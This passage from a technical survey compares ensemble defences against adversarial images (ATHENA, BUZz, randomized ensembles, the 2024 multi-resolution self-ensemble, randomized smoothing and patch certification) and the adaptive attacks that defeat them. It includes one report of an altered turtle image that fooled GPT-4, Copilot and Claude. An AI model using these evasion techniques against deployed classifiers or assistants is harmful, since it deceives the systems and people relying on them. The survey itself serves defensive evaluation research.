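2. Compute an FGSM step of 0.01 against that module and add it to the image.
3. Stop if the total change now exceeds the allowed distortion.
4. Cross off every module that the new image fools, and repeat until enough modules are crossed off.

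Distortion is the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the original image. With distortion limited to 0.05, the attack fooled the vote on 7.4% of 500 images, and an image fooled about one of the 22 modules on average. With a limit of 0.275, it fooled the vote on 71.8%, and an image fooled 18 modules on average. These stronger examples took 34 seconds each to generate.

These limits are easier to judge as brightness levels. If an image's brightness values have a root mean square of 0.5, a distortion of 0.05 typically changes each value by about six levels, slightly less than the standard budget of eight. A distortion of 0.275 changes each value by about 35 levels, which is easy to see.

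The low success rate at 0.05 is probably due more to the attack than to the defence. On the same assumption, each FGSM step adds a distortion of 0.02. The attack can therefore take only two steps before reaching the limit if they all point the same way, or six if they are at right angles to each other. It must mislead 11 or more modules in those few steps. PGD on the modules' combined loss could take hundreds of small steps within the same limit, each one accounting for all 22 modules. The greedy attack also never rechecks the modules it has crossed off, although a later step may make them classify the image correctly again.

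### Do cost and visibility count as defence?

Meng and colleagues argue that a defence also succeeds if it makes attacks computationally demanding or visible. They point out that 34 seconds is 170 times as long as an attack on the undefended network takes. With 72 MNIST modules, the strongest attack took 610 seconds per image, or 310 times as long. On their project page, *ATHENA is a Framework for Building Adversarial Defense*, they predict that attackers facing larger ensembles will eventually give up.

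A delay of 34 seconds is unlikely to stop an attacker who needs only one image to work. The attacker spends this time once per image, and can reuse the image if the ensemble is deterministic. The owner has to run 22 networks on every image, including harmless ones. The times also depend on the attack used, so a more efficient search could reduce them.

The argument about visibility is stronger, but the tests show only that the greedy attack needed changes of 35 brightness levels. ATHENA would be robust by the usual standards if every attack needed changes that large. Meng and colleagues also added a detector, which caught 89.8% of their white-box MNIST examples. The greedy attack did not try to evade the detector, and He and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can evade detectors with little additional change.

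Their other white-box attack averages gradients over modules and over random transformations, which is closer to the right test. However, the transformations are rotations of up to 20 degrees, Gaussian noise and shifts of up to a quarter of the image. Most of ATHENA's modules use something else, such as a rotation of exactly 180 degrees, a median filter or a reduced set of colours.

The paper's formula does not make clear whether the attack also includes each module's own transformation. If the attack omits these transformations, the gradient for the 180-degree module comes from a nearly upright image, which that module never sees. If it includes them, the attacker is unnecessarily restricted to changes that also survive random rotations and shifts, and the attack would need BPDA for the modules that block gradients. Meng and colleagues do not mention using BPDA.

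The attack reportedly succeeded more often as it used more of the modules, without needing larger changes to the input. This suggests that a joint attack built around the real transformations could be considerably more effective.

One web search and one preprint search found no independent retest of ATHENA. The closest is the MNIST study by Liao and colleagues, which also used a pool of 72 transformations and found limited robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that the adaptive tests designers run on their own defences are often too weak, so ATHENA's white-box figures deserve little weight until someone runs the full attack.

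### Rejecting images when the modules disagree

An ensemble can also leave an image unlabelled. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes BUZz, an ensemble that returns a class only if all its modules agree and otherwise marks the image as adversarial. The regions where the modules disagree form "buffer zones" between the classes, and an attacker has to move an image all the way across one to get a wrong label.

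Each module first applies a secret linear transformation Ax + b, with fixed matrix A and vector b, and then resizes the image. The CIFAR-10 version with eight modules uses sizes from 32×32 to 104×104 pixels, so it enlarges images. The aim is to make adversarial examples harder to transfer between modules, not to remove detail.

Mahmood and colleagues tested BUZz against black-box attackers who had all the training data and could query the defence without limit. The attackers trained a substitute network on the defence's answers and used it to make adversarial examples. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it and gives the share of all images that the defence labelled correctly or rejected under attack.

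| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Correct or rejected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 modules | 85% | 32% | 58% |
| 4 modules | 81% | 14% | 70% |
| 8 modules | 76% | 7% | 71% |
| One ordinary network that rejects below 99% confidence | 79% | 11% | 70% |

An ordinary network without rejection had a clean accuracy of 93%. Going from four modules to eight halved the attack success rate but lowered clean accuracy by another five points, so the total in the last column barely changed. A single network with a strict confidence threshold did about as well as four modules. Mahmood and colleagues found that thresholds worked less well on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and warned that an attacker could aim for high-confidence errors.

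When all modules must agree, differences in which clean images they get wrong cause false alarms, whereas under majority voting those differences help. If eight modules were each right on 93% of clean images, independently, all eight would be right on only 56%. BUZz reaches 76% because its modules tend to fail on the same clean images.

The figures also include every rejected adversarial image as a success for the defence. That makes sense if a person can check rejected images, as in a system that screens uploads. In a driverless car, an attacker may do enough harm just by getting a stop sign rejected, which requires changing only one module's answer. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports separately how many adversarial images a defence classifies correctly and how many it only flags. Anyone building an ensemble that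 rejects images should do the same, and should also report how many clean images it rejects.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared BUZz with eight other defences against black-box attacks. Under the attack that did most damage to an undefended CIFAR-10 network, BUZz with eight modules raised accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, again counting rejections. It lowered clean accuracy by 17.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.77 on Fashion-MNIST. Seven of the nine defences raised accuracy by less than 25 points under every attack. Mahmood and colleagues think rejection helps partly because a rejected image gives the attacker no class label for training the substitute.

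*Besting the black-box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 85% robust accuracy for a further version, also against black-box attacks. These results don't apply to an attacker who has the weights. BUZz's transformations are linear and let gradients through, so such an attacker can run PGD on all the modules together, aiming for the same wrong class in each.

### Picking one module at random

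Choosing a module at random keeps the attacker from knowing which one will classify the image. *MULDEF* (Srisakaokul, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) used up to five networks this way and reported that accuracy under white-box attack rose by 22% to 74%. The rule takes little computation because only one network runs per image, but it loses the benefit of combining modules. Its expected accuracy is the average of the modules' accuracies, and for the 2018 degraded ensemble that average was lower under attack than the ordinary network's accuracy.

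PGD on the modules' average loss, the obvious attack on such an ensemble, can miss perturbations that work, as Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. Suppose two modules have gradients at right angles, and fooling either one takes an L2 change of 1. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can fool one of them and so cause an error half the time. If the attacker instead moves along the average gradient, the change along each module's gradient is only 1.2 × 0.71 = 0.85, so both stay correct and the ensemble wrongly appears perfectly robust.

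Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, deals with the modules one at a time, starting with those the ensemble picks most often. For each module, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adds a push towards it to the current perturbation. It then rescales the result to the allowed size and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. ARC repeats this over many small steps. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every module classifies the input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a perturbation, a guarantee that PGD on the average loss lacks.

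The main tests of ARC used pairs of networks produced by boosted adversarial training. The first network in each pair gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second learns from examples made to fool the first. The ensemble uses the first network about 90% of the time.

| Dataset and network | L-infinity budget | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
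| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The apparent gain of 10 to 15 points was actually a loss of about five. Under ARC, the pair was most robust when it always used the first network, which removes the randomness. Restarting PGD ten times did not strengthen the attack. The ResNet-20 pair's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%, because a higher average loss does not necessarily mean more errors.

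Dbouk and Shanbhag also picked one of three DVERGE modules at random, with equal probability. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the average loss and 14.88% under ARC. Each module correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so poor transfer did not protect this ensemble either.

Choosing a module at random is even weaker if the attacker can try again. An image that fools one module in three has an 87% chance of causing at least one error in five attempts. The designer can prevent this by always choosing the same module for the same image, but then the choice must depend on a secret that the attacker can't learn.

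### Memory and running time

An ensemble of K equally large networks takes up K times the memory of one, even if it uses only one module at a time. A Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width of 10, which Meng and colleagues list for CIFAR-100, has about 36.5 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, one such network takes up 146 megabytes, and an ensemble of 22 takes up about 3.2 gigabytes.

If all the modules run in parallel, the ensemble takes as long as its slowest module, as Meng and colleagues point out. If they share a single processor that one network would already fully use, 22 modules take about 22 times as long as one. An ensemble that requires unanimity can stop at the first disagreement, and one that uses a majority vote can stop once no other class can catch up. Stopping early doesn't change the answer, but an attacker may be able to infer from the time taken how close the vote was.

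The transformations can take longer to run than the networks. ATHENA's slowest transformation took less time than the network on CIFAR-100 but more on MNIST, where the networks are small. Wei and colleagues needed 0.19 seconds to rotate a colour photograph, 6 seconds to apply a median filter and 59 seconds to apply a non-local filter, which averages similar patches from a wider area. The non-local filter took longer than Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which needed 13 to 23 seconds on the same machine to make an adversarial example. Faster code would probably shorten these times, but anyone building an ensemble should measure them before choosing a transformation.

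Larger ensembles also take more computation to test. An attack that takes 8 million gradient computations for four modules takes 44 million for 22 and 144 million for 72. Since similar modules soon stop adding protection, a builder can start with three or four and keep each additional module only if attacking the whole ensemble then requires a clearly larger change to the input.

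## The multi-resolution ensemble of 2024 and the attacks on it

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble from a single network, which receives several degraded copies of a picture at once and makes predictions at many of its layers. They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. A few months later, other researchers published an attack that seemed to reduce these figures to almost zero. Fort then found an error in their code. The corrected attack was weaker but still removed most of the robustness.

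### Four copies in one stack

The defence shrinks each CIFAR picture to 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, enlarges these versions back to 32×32 and stacks them with the original. Each version has three colour channels, so the network receives 12 channels instead of three. The defence also adds random noise to every version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took these ideas from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and sees less detail and colour away from the centre of its view.

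In the 2018 ensemble, each network saw one degraded copy of the image. In the 2024 ensemble, a single network sees all the copies together, including one at full resolution, so shrinking cannot keep the perturbation out and the defence depends more on the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 during training, or 51 brightness levels (another passage of the paper gives 0.1). This hides an eight-level change at any single pixel, but it hides a coordinated change much less well. As with the 2018 ensemble, brightness shifts across whole blocks (here 8×8 pixels) survive shrinking by averaging, and moving a copy by three pixels displaces such a pattern by less than half a block.

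For their main experiments, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from ResNet-152, a large network already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first and last layers to fit the 12 channels and the CIFAR classes, then trained the whole network briefly. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, had to be small because higher rates could give good clean accuracy but not the robustness. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined, so stopping when clean accuracy is highest may miss the most robust version.

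### Predictions from inside the network

A network normally predicts the label only at its last layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attached a linear probe to each earlier layer. A probe is a single layer of weights trained to predict the label from the activations at that point, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The researchers call these combined predictions a self-ensemble.

They had noticed that an attack on the network's final answer mostly leaves the predictions from earlier layers correct. In one test on CIFAR-10, they altered 128 images by up to 8/255 so that the network chose a wrong class. The accuracy of the probes hardly changed except at the last few layers. When they attacked one probe directly, its accuracy fell to 0%, but the attack mainly affected nearby layers. The early, middle and late layers behaved roughly like three separate groups.

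Adversarial examples transfer poorly between distant layers. As with DVERGE, this is weak evidence of protection against a joint attack. The layers of one network are also far from independent, since everything a late layer receives has passed through the early ones.

### CrossMax on a small table

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed the CrossMax rule to stop one very confident predictor from deciding the result. They took the idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The rule has three steps:

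1. For each predictor, subtract its highest logit from all its logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any predictor now gives it.
3. Score each class by its median value across the predictors, and return the class with the highest score. For layers, which differ in quality, use the k-th highest value instead of the median.

The table applies the rule to made-up logits from three layers. The picture shows a cat, and the attacker has fooled only the late layer.

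| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Middle layer | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Late layer | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the logits | 2.0 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| Early layer after step 1 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Middle layer after step 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Late layer after step 1 | −8.0 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Early layer after step 2 | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Middle layer after step 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
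| Late layer after step 2 | −8.0 | 0 | −7.0 |
| CrossMax score (median) | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Averaging gives "dog" and CrossMax gives "cat". Raising the late layer's logit for "dog" from 9 to 90 would not change the CrossMax scores.

Both subtractions and their order affect accuracy under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and attacked them at 4/255. Accuracy was 22% with the full rule, 4% without the second subtraction, and 0% without the first subtraction or with the order reversed.

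### How CrossMax misleads a gradient attack

The rule also makes gradients much less useful, which follows from its definition. Write a_{p,c} for the value that predictor p gives class c after step 1. Then the final score of class c is

$$s_c = a_{(k),c} - a_{(1),c}$$

where a_{(1),c} is the highest value any predictor gives the class and a_{(k),c} is the k-th highest. With three predictors, the median is the case k = 2.

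Each class's score therefore depends on only two predictors at a time, so its gradient gives PGD no information about how to fool the others. If at least k predictors rank a class first, both terms are exactly zero and stay zero under small changes to the image. In the example, the score for "cat" has no gradient, even though the attacker's main goal is to lower it.

The gradient can even point the wrong way. The score for "truck" is −4.0 − (−2.0) = −2.0, where the first number comes from the early layer and the second from the middle layer. An attacker aiming for "truck" can raise this score by lowering the middle layer's value for "truck", even though that layer is the closest to predicting it. Averaging the logits avoids both problems, because every layer contributes to every class and always in the right direction.

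The formula also allows ties. With k = 3, if three layers rank "cat" first and three others rank "dog" first, both classes score 0, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. Anyone considering CrossMax should count how often such ties occur on both clean and attacked images.

### The reported results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, which runs two variants of PGD in sequence. Their headline figures come from three self-ensembles, trained separately and combined with CrossMax. The table also shows the lower accuracy they list after the second attack.

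| Dataset and model | Clean | Reported robust accuracy | After the second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, multi-resolution network alone | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, multi-resolution network alone | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
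| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The best adversarially trained models in the comparison scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The new defence's reported scores came close to the first figure and beat the second by more than five points, but its scores in the last column beat neither.

The two columns probably differ because of the randomness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back into the network. The network draws new noise on this second pass, so some images that fooled it once will get the right label. Measuring a random defence this way is reasonable only if the attack is designed to make each image work reliably. AutoAttack stops passing an image to its next attack after one success, even a lucky one, so some of these images were weaker than they could have been.

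The samples were also small. The CIFAR-10 result is based on 128 images, of which the ensemble classified 92 correctly, so sampling error alone could put the true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 79%. The CIFAR-100 result is based on 512 images.

A few epochs of adversarial training with FGSM raised the reported figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10 to show that the robustness did not depend on ImageNet. They reported 64.06% for its self-ensemble on 1,024 images, and 44.53% after the second attack.

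They knew that gradient masking could explain such results, so they tested for it by removing parts of CrossMax. On CIFAR-100, a self-ensemble with light adversarial training scored 57.81% with full CrossMax and 40.62% with a plain average of the logits. They argued that if CrossMax had been accidentally masking gradients, removing it would have made robustness collapse. But the version with the plain average still applied noise and random shifts to the input, which can also mask gradients.

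The same experiment gives an idea of how noisy the measurements were. When the predictors' logits are averaged, subtracting each predictor's highest logit lowers every class by the same amount, so it cannot change the label. The two versions are therefore the same classifier, yet they scored 40.62% and 48.44%.

### Perturbations that people can read

The most unusual evidence for the defence was that attacks on it changed pictures in ways that made sense to a person, whereas adversarial perturbations for ordinary networks look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took CIFAR-100 pictures, chose a wrong class for each and followed the ensemble's gradient for 400 steps, allowing changes of up to 128/255. To turn a pear into "apple", the attack added an edge that split the pear into two apples. A cloud became the snow on a mountain, and an elephant became green and spiky when the target was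 "dinosaur".

They also started from a plain grey image and obtained recognisable pictures of the classes. Their own model, an adversarially trained model and an ordinary ResNet-152 all classified one picture made this way as an apple. When pictures were made in the same way for either of the other two models, only the model they were made for assigned them to the intended class. They took such results as support for what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: a model whose adversarial examples typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

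This is a better argument than most defences have had. Following pure noise would hardly produce an apple, so the gradients do carry information about what objects look like. But robustness requires that no perturbation within 8/255 fools the model, and finding a readable change at 16 times that budget doesn't rule out an unreadable one within it that fools the model.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the argument further. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers that had not been made robust. They built the perturbation as a sum of layers of every size from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, and added noise and random shifts during the search. The resulting pictures were recognisable too. They present this as support for using several resolutions, but it also means that readable perturbations can come from the way the search is set up. The defended model itself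 shrinks and shifts its input and adds noise, so these steps shape any attack that follows its gradient. Shrinking by averaging, for example, pushes all the pixels of a block in the same direction, which favours large shapes over speckle.

Readable perturbations also transferred well to models without this defence. A picture of a turtle, altered by up to 30/255 to resemble "a cannon", led GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus to describe a cannon.

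### The attack

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), including Carlini and Tramèr, tested whether the ensemble's robustness was real. To look for signs that AutoAttack had failed, they first plotted how the loss changes around an image. The surface was too rough for the gradient at one point to be a useful guide to the loss nearby.

They also ran a unit test on the attack, which checks whether it finds an adversarial example in cases where one is known to exist. A sound attack should pass nearly every time, but this one passed 60% of the time, so its failure on the real defence is weak evidence of robustness.

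They then removed the two obstacles separately, using existing techniques. For CrossMax, they computed the attack on a version of the model that averages the layers' predictions. A perturbation that makes most layers confidently wrong should also defeat CrossMax, whichever value the rule selects. For the noise and random shifts, they used EOT.

In the corrected version, the attack cut robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10, a relative drop of 82%, and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100, a relative drop of 72%. The remaining accuracy is close to the 15% that ME-Net kept on CIFAR-10 under a similar attack. Oddly, the ensemble kept more accuracy on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, though a longer search might close that gap.

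### Twenty budgets instead of one

The first version of the attack, posted in November 2024, had reported accuracies near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes what went wrong. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each refining the result of the one before. Within a round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round took the already altered image as its starting point. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original and x⁽ʳ⁾ the image after round r, the code enforced

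$$\|x^{(r)} - x^{(r-1)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\text{instead of}\quad \|x^{(r)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

After n rounds, the total change could therefore reach nε. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after the second round, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.5/255 after the fourth. Twenty rounds allowed a change of up to 160/255, and the limit after sixteen was already large enough to replace any picture with plain grey.

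Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack before the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He wrote his own implementation, which tracked the size of the perturbation, and could not get the same results. He then read the attackers' private code. Zhang agreed with his diagnosis by email on December 10, and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later.

The fix is to measure every round's change from the original image. This raised the final accuracies from near zero to 10.9% and 13.6%, so the attack still worked, but less well than the error had made it appear. Some of the most experienced attackers in the field had made the mistake, and comparing each finished image with the original would have caught it. Attack code needs this check as much as a defence needs testing with an adaptive attack, because a bug in either can produce the result its designer expects.

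### Fort's reply

Fort accepts that the defence is somewhat vulnerable to adaptive attacks but argues that it keeps meaningful robustness. He points out that Zhang and colleagues attacked a model based on a quick public demonstration. He ran his own adaptive attack, limited to perturbations of 8/255, on a stronger self-ensemble that uses all 54 ResNet-152 layers from which the original study had read predictions. Under this attack, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

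| Test | Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | Three self-ensembles | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Zhang and colleagues, before the adaptive attack | Demonstration version | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected adaptive attack | Demonstration version | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Fort, adaptive attack | One self-ensemble, 54 layers | – | Above 20% |

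According to Fort, neither side ran an adaptive attack on the three combined self-ensembles behind the main claims. The gap between 13.6% and 20% is hard to interpret because both the models and the attacks differed. A stronger model or a weaker attack would raise the figure. Fort does not report how many images he used or how long his attack ran.

Even so, if the accuracy is close to 20%, his own attack removed more than half of the 46.29% originally reported for one self-ensemble on CIFAR-100. The defence would also be far below the 42.67% of the adversarially trained model that it had seemed to beat.

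Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because the altered image can look to people like the class the model chose. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed an audience two pictures altered within the standard budget of 8/255. The model classified the first, a house, as a road, and the second, the sea, as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same ones as the model.

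The objection is fair in principle, since the standard budget assumes that such changes never alter what a picture shows, and CIFAR images are tiny and often ambiguous. But two pictures chosen by the defence's designer can't show how often an attack alters what people see. A single self-ensemble classifies about 66% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so a fall to 20% means the attack changes the answer on about 46 of every 100 images. People would have to be misled on most of those for the argument to defend the original claim. A proper test would show viewers a random sample of successful attacks, mixed with the unaltered pictures and with equally large perturbations made for another model.

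### Reproductions and similar cases

Jabary (2025) independently reproduced the defence in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis at TU Wien and ETH Zürich, and reached a less favourable conclusion than the original study. He first rebuilt the defence from its description, then switched to the designers' code, which contained steps missing from the original paper, such as randomly reordering the resolutions in the stack. He compared all eight combinations of three training measures: the noise and shifts, the reordering, and light adversarial training with FGSM. Reordering alone lowered robustness, and all three together worked best.

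Under the harder attacks, the self-ensemble did better than the network's last layer alone. But Jabary concludes that robustness with no trade-off is still not possible without adversarial training. His main tests used only CIFAR-10, with FGSM, PGD and geometric patterns laid over the images. They omitted the adaptive attack, so the results may still overstate the defence's robustness.

Jabary needed graphics processors with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, which reduces one advantage of using a single network. ETH-DISCO's *self ensembling resnet152*, a set of published weights from the same reproduction, lets others test the design without training it.

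Later defences with the same components have shown the same gap between standard and adaptive attacks. Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small convolutional network in front of an adversarially trained classifier and combined several such models in a randomised ensemble. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ensemble scored 90.8% under the full AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They built it mainly to expose the weakness of AutoAttack. Gradients pass through every step of the front-end network, so a tester who looks only for rounding and other steps that block gradients would miss the problem.

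The rule for combining predictions seems to matter little once the attacker averages out the randomness. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, a defence for models that keep adapting to new data while in use. SAFER makes several randomly altered copies of each input and gives more weight to the predictions it judges reliable. Under an EOT attack on the complete system, two versions of this weighting did no better than a plain mean. The paper attributes the weakness to the random alterations and limits its robustness claims to attacks transferred from another model. A builder can run the same comparison early, because if a plain mean is as robust under EOT as a more elaborate rule, the elaborate rule only makes the ensemble harder to test.

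## Ensembles with proofs and ensembles trained on attacks

The robustness figures so far were measured under attack, and a better attack can lower any of them. A builder who wants more reliable robustness can vote over degraded copies of the image in a way that allows a mathematical proof, or train the ensemble on attacks against itself. Researchers report proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which it is proven that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. Unlike accuracy measured under attack, certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robustness.

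### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all with one network and returns the most common class. Random Self-Ensemble had used noise in a similar way without a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee possible for Gaussian noise. If f is the network and η is noise with standard deviation σ at every value, the smoothed classifier is

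$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Certifying one picture takes four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many of them receive the candidate class.
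3. Calculate from the count a value p that is below the true probability with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate class together with the radius R. Otherwise, return no label.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. No perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than R can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this rules out every attack that changes each value by up to 2.7 brightness levels, and also attacks that make larger changes to fewer values.

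The proof is based on the worst network that would fit the observed votes. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies of a picture are labelled "cat", and an attacker shifts the picture, and so the centre of the copies, by δ. The shift does most damage if the network's errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For 99% of the original copies to be on the near side, this boundary must be 2.33σ from the original picture. To win, the attacker must move the centre past the boundary, so that more than half the copies fall on the wrong side. With σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 63% of the votes, and a shift of 0.58 could reduce it to 50%. No other network with the same vote share loses more votes, so the guarantee holds however complicated the network is.

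As with Random Self-Ensemble, the network has to train with the noise. More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, as the ImageNet results show:

| L2 radius | Best noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

With these radii, the proof gives little protection against L-infinity attacks on large photographs, where the attacker may change every pixel. A photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by one brightness level gives an L2 norm of about 1.5. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of only a third of a level per value, while the usual ImageNet budget allows four levels.

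Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on one graphics card. Using fewer copies is faster but limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote of 100 copies proves only that p is above about 93%, which gives a radius of at most 1.5σ, compared with about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

A deployed system can predict the label without computing the certificate. With 100 copies, this took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but the vote was too close to give an answer on 12% of clean pictures. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to prevent an answer with a perturbation smaller than R, by pushing the vote close to a tie. The proof rules out a wrong label from the ideal vote, but doesn't guarantee that a limited number of copies will produce the right one.

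### Voting over bands of the picture

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign can change the covered pixels freely but can't change the rest. Against this kind of attack, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replace the noise with a much harsher degradation. Their network sees only one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time, with a special "no data" value everywhere else. It classifies one band starting at each column, wrapping around at the edge, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

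A square patch m pixels wide touches at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. For a CIFAR-10 picture with m = 5 and s = 4, that is 8 of the 32 bands. In the worst case, each of them switches its vote from the right class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if the winning class leads by more than

$$2(m+s-1)$$

votes, or 16 in this example. If "cat" has 25 votes and "dog" has 7, the attacker can reduce the result to 17 against 15, and "cat" still wins. If the vote is 24 against 8, the attacker can force a tie.

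This argument holds whatever the attacker draws on the patch and however the network works. The method also runs the network on every possible band, 32 for each CIFAR-10 picture, so it counts the votes exactly instead of estimating them. This raised certified accuracy by about seven points compared with using a random sample of bands.

Showing the network adjacent pixels is important because a block is less likely than scattered pixels to include part of an attacked patch, and it is easier to recognise. Suppose an attacker controls a 3×3 patch of an 8×8 picture and the network receives only four pixels. Four pixels chosen separately at random have a 46% chance of including at least one attacked pixel, while a randomly placed 2×2 block has a 25% chance.

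Wider bands raise clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy. On MNIST, bands two pixels wide gave 96.8% clean accuracy and 53.2% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches. With bands nine pixels wide, clean accuracy rose to 98.8% but certified accuracy fell to 8.2%, because each patch touched 13 of the 28 bands instead of 6.

The table shows the final test results. An earlier certified defence by Chiang and colleagues calculated how far the patch could change each layer's output.

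| Dataset and patch | Earlier defence, clean | Earlier defence, certified | Band voting, clean | Band voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 92.0% | 60.4% | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 47.8% | 30.3% | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | – | – | 44.6% | 13.9% |

Band voting works well for small pictures, but on ImageNet it misclassifies more than half of the clean photographs. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises the loss of clean accuracy and the extra running time, but its main objection is that the guarantee assumes a patch of known size and placement. In medical images, disturbances can be irregular or spread over several regions. Even two separate 5×5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands on a CIFAR-10 picture, and changing 16 votes can erase a lead of 32, the largest possible.

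The guarantee also doesn't hold if the attacker can change every pixel slightly, because the attack then affects every band. When Levine and Feizi tried an L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, their defence was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### What the 2018 ensemble lacks

Both proofs use a limit on how far the attacker can move the vote, and this limit can be calculated without knowing anything about the network. In band voting, most voters receive inputs that don't contain the patch. In randomized smoothing, every copy of the altered picture contains the perturbation, but the distributions of noisy copies of the original and altered pictures overlap. With σ = 0.25 and an L2 change of 0.25, no class can gain or lose more than 38% of the votes, however fragile the network is.

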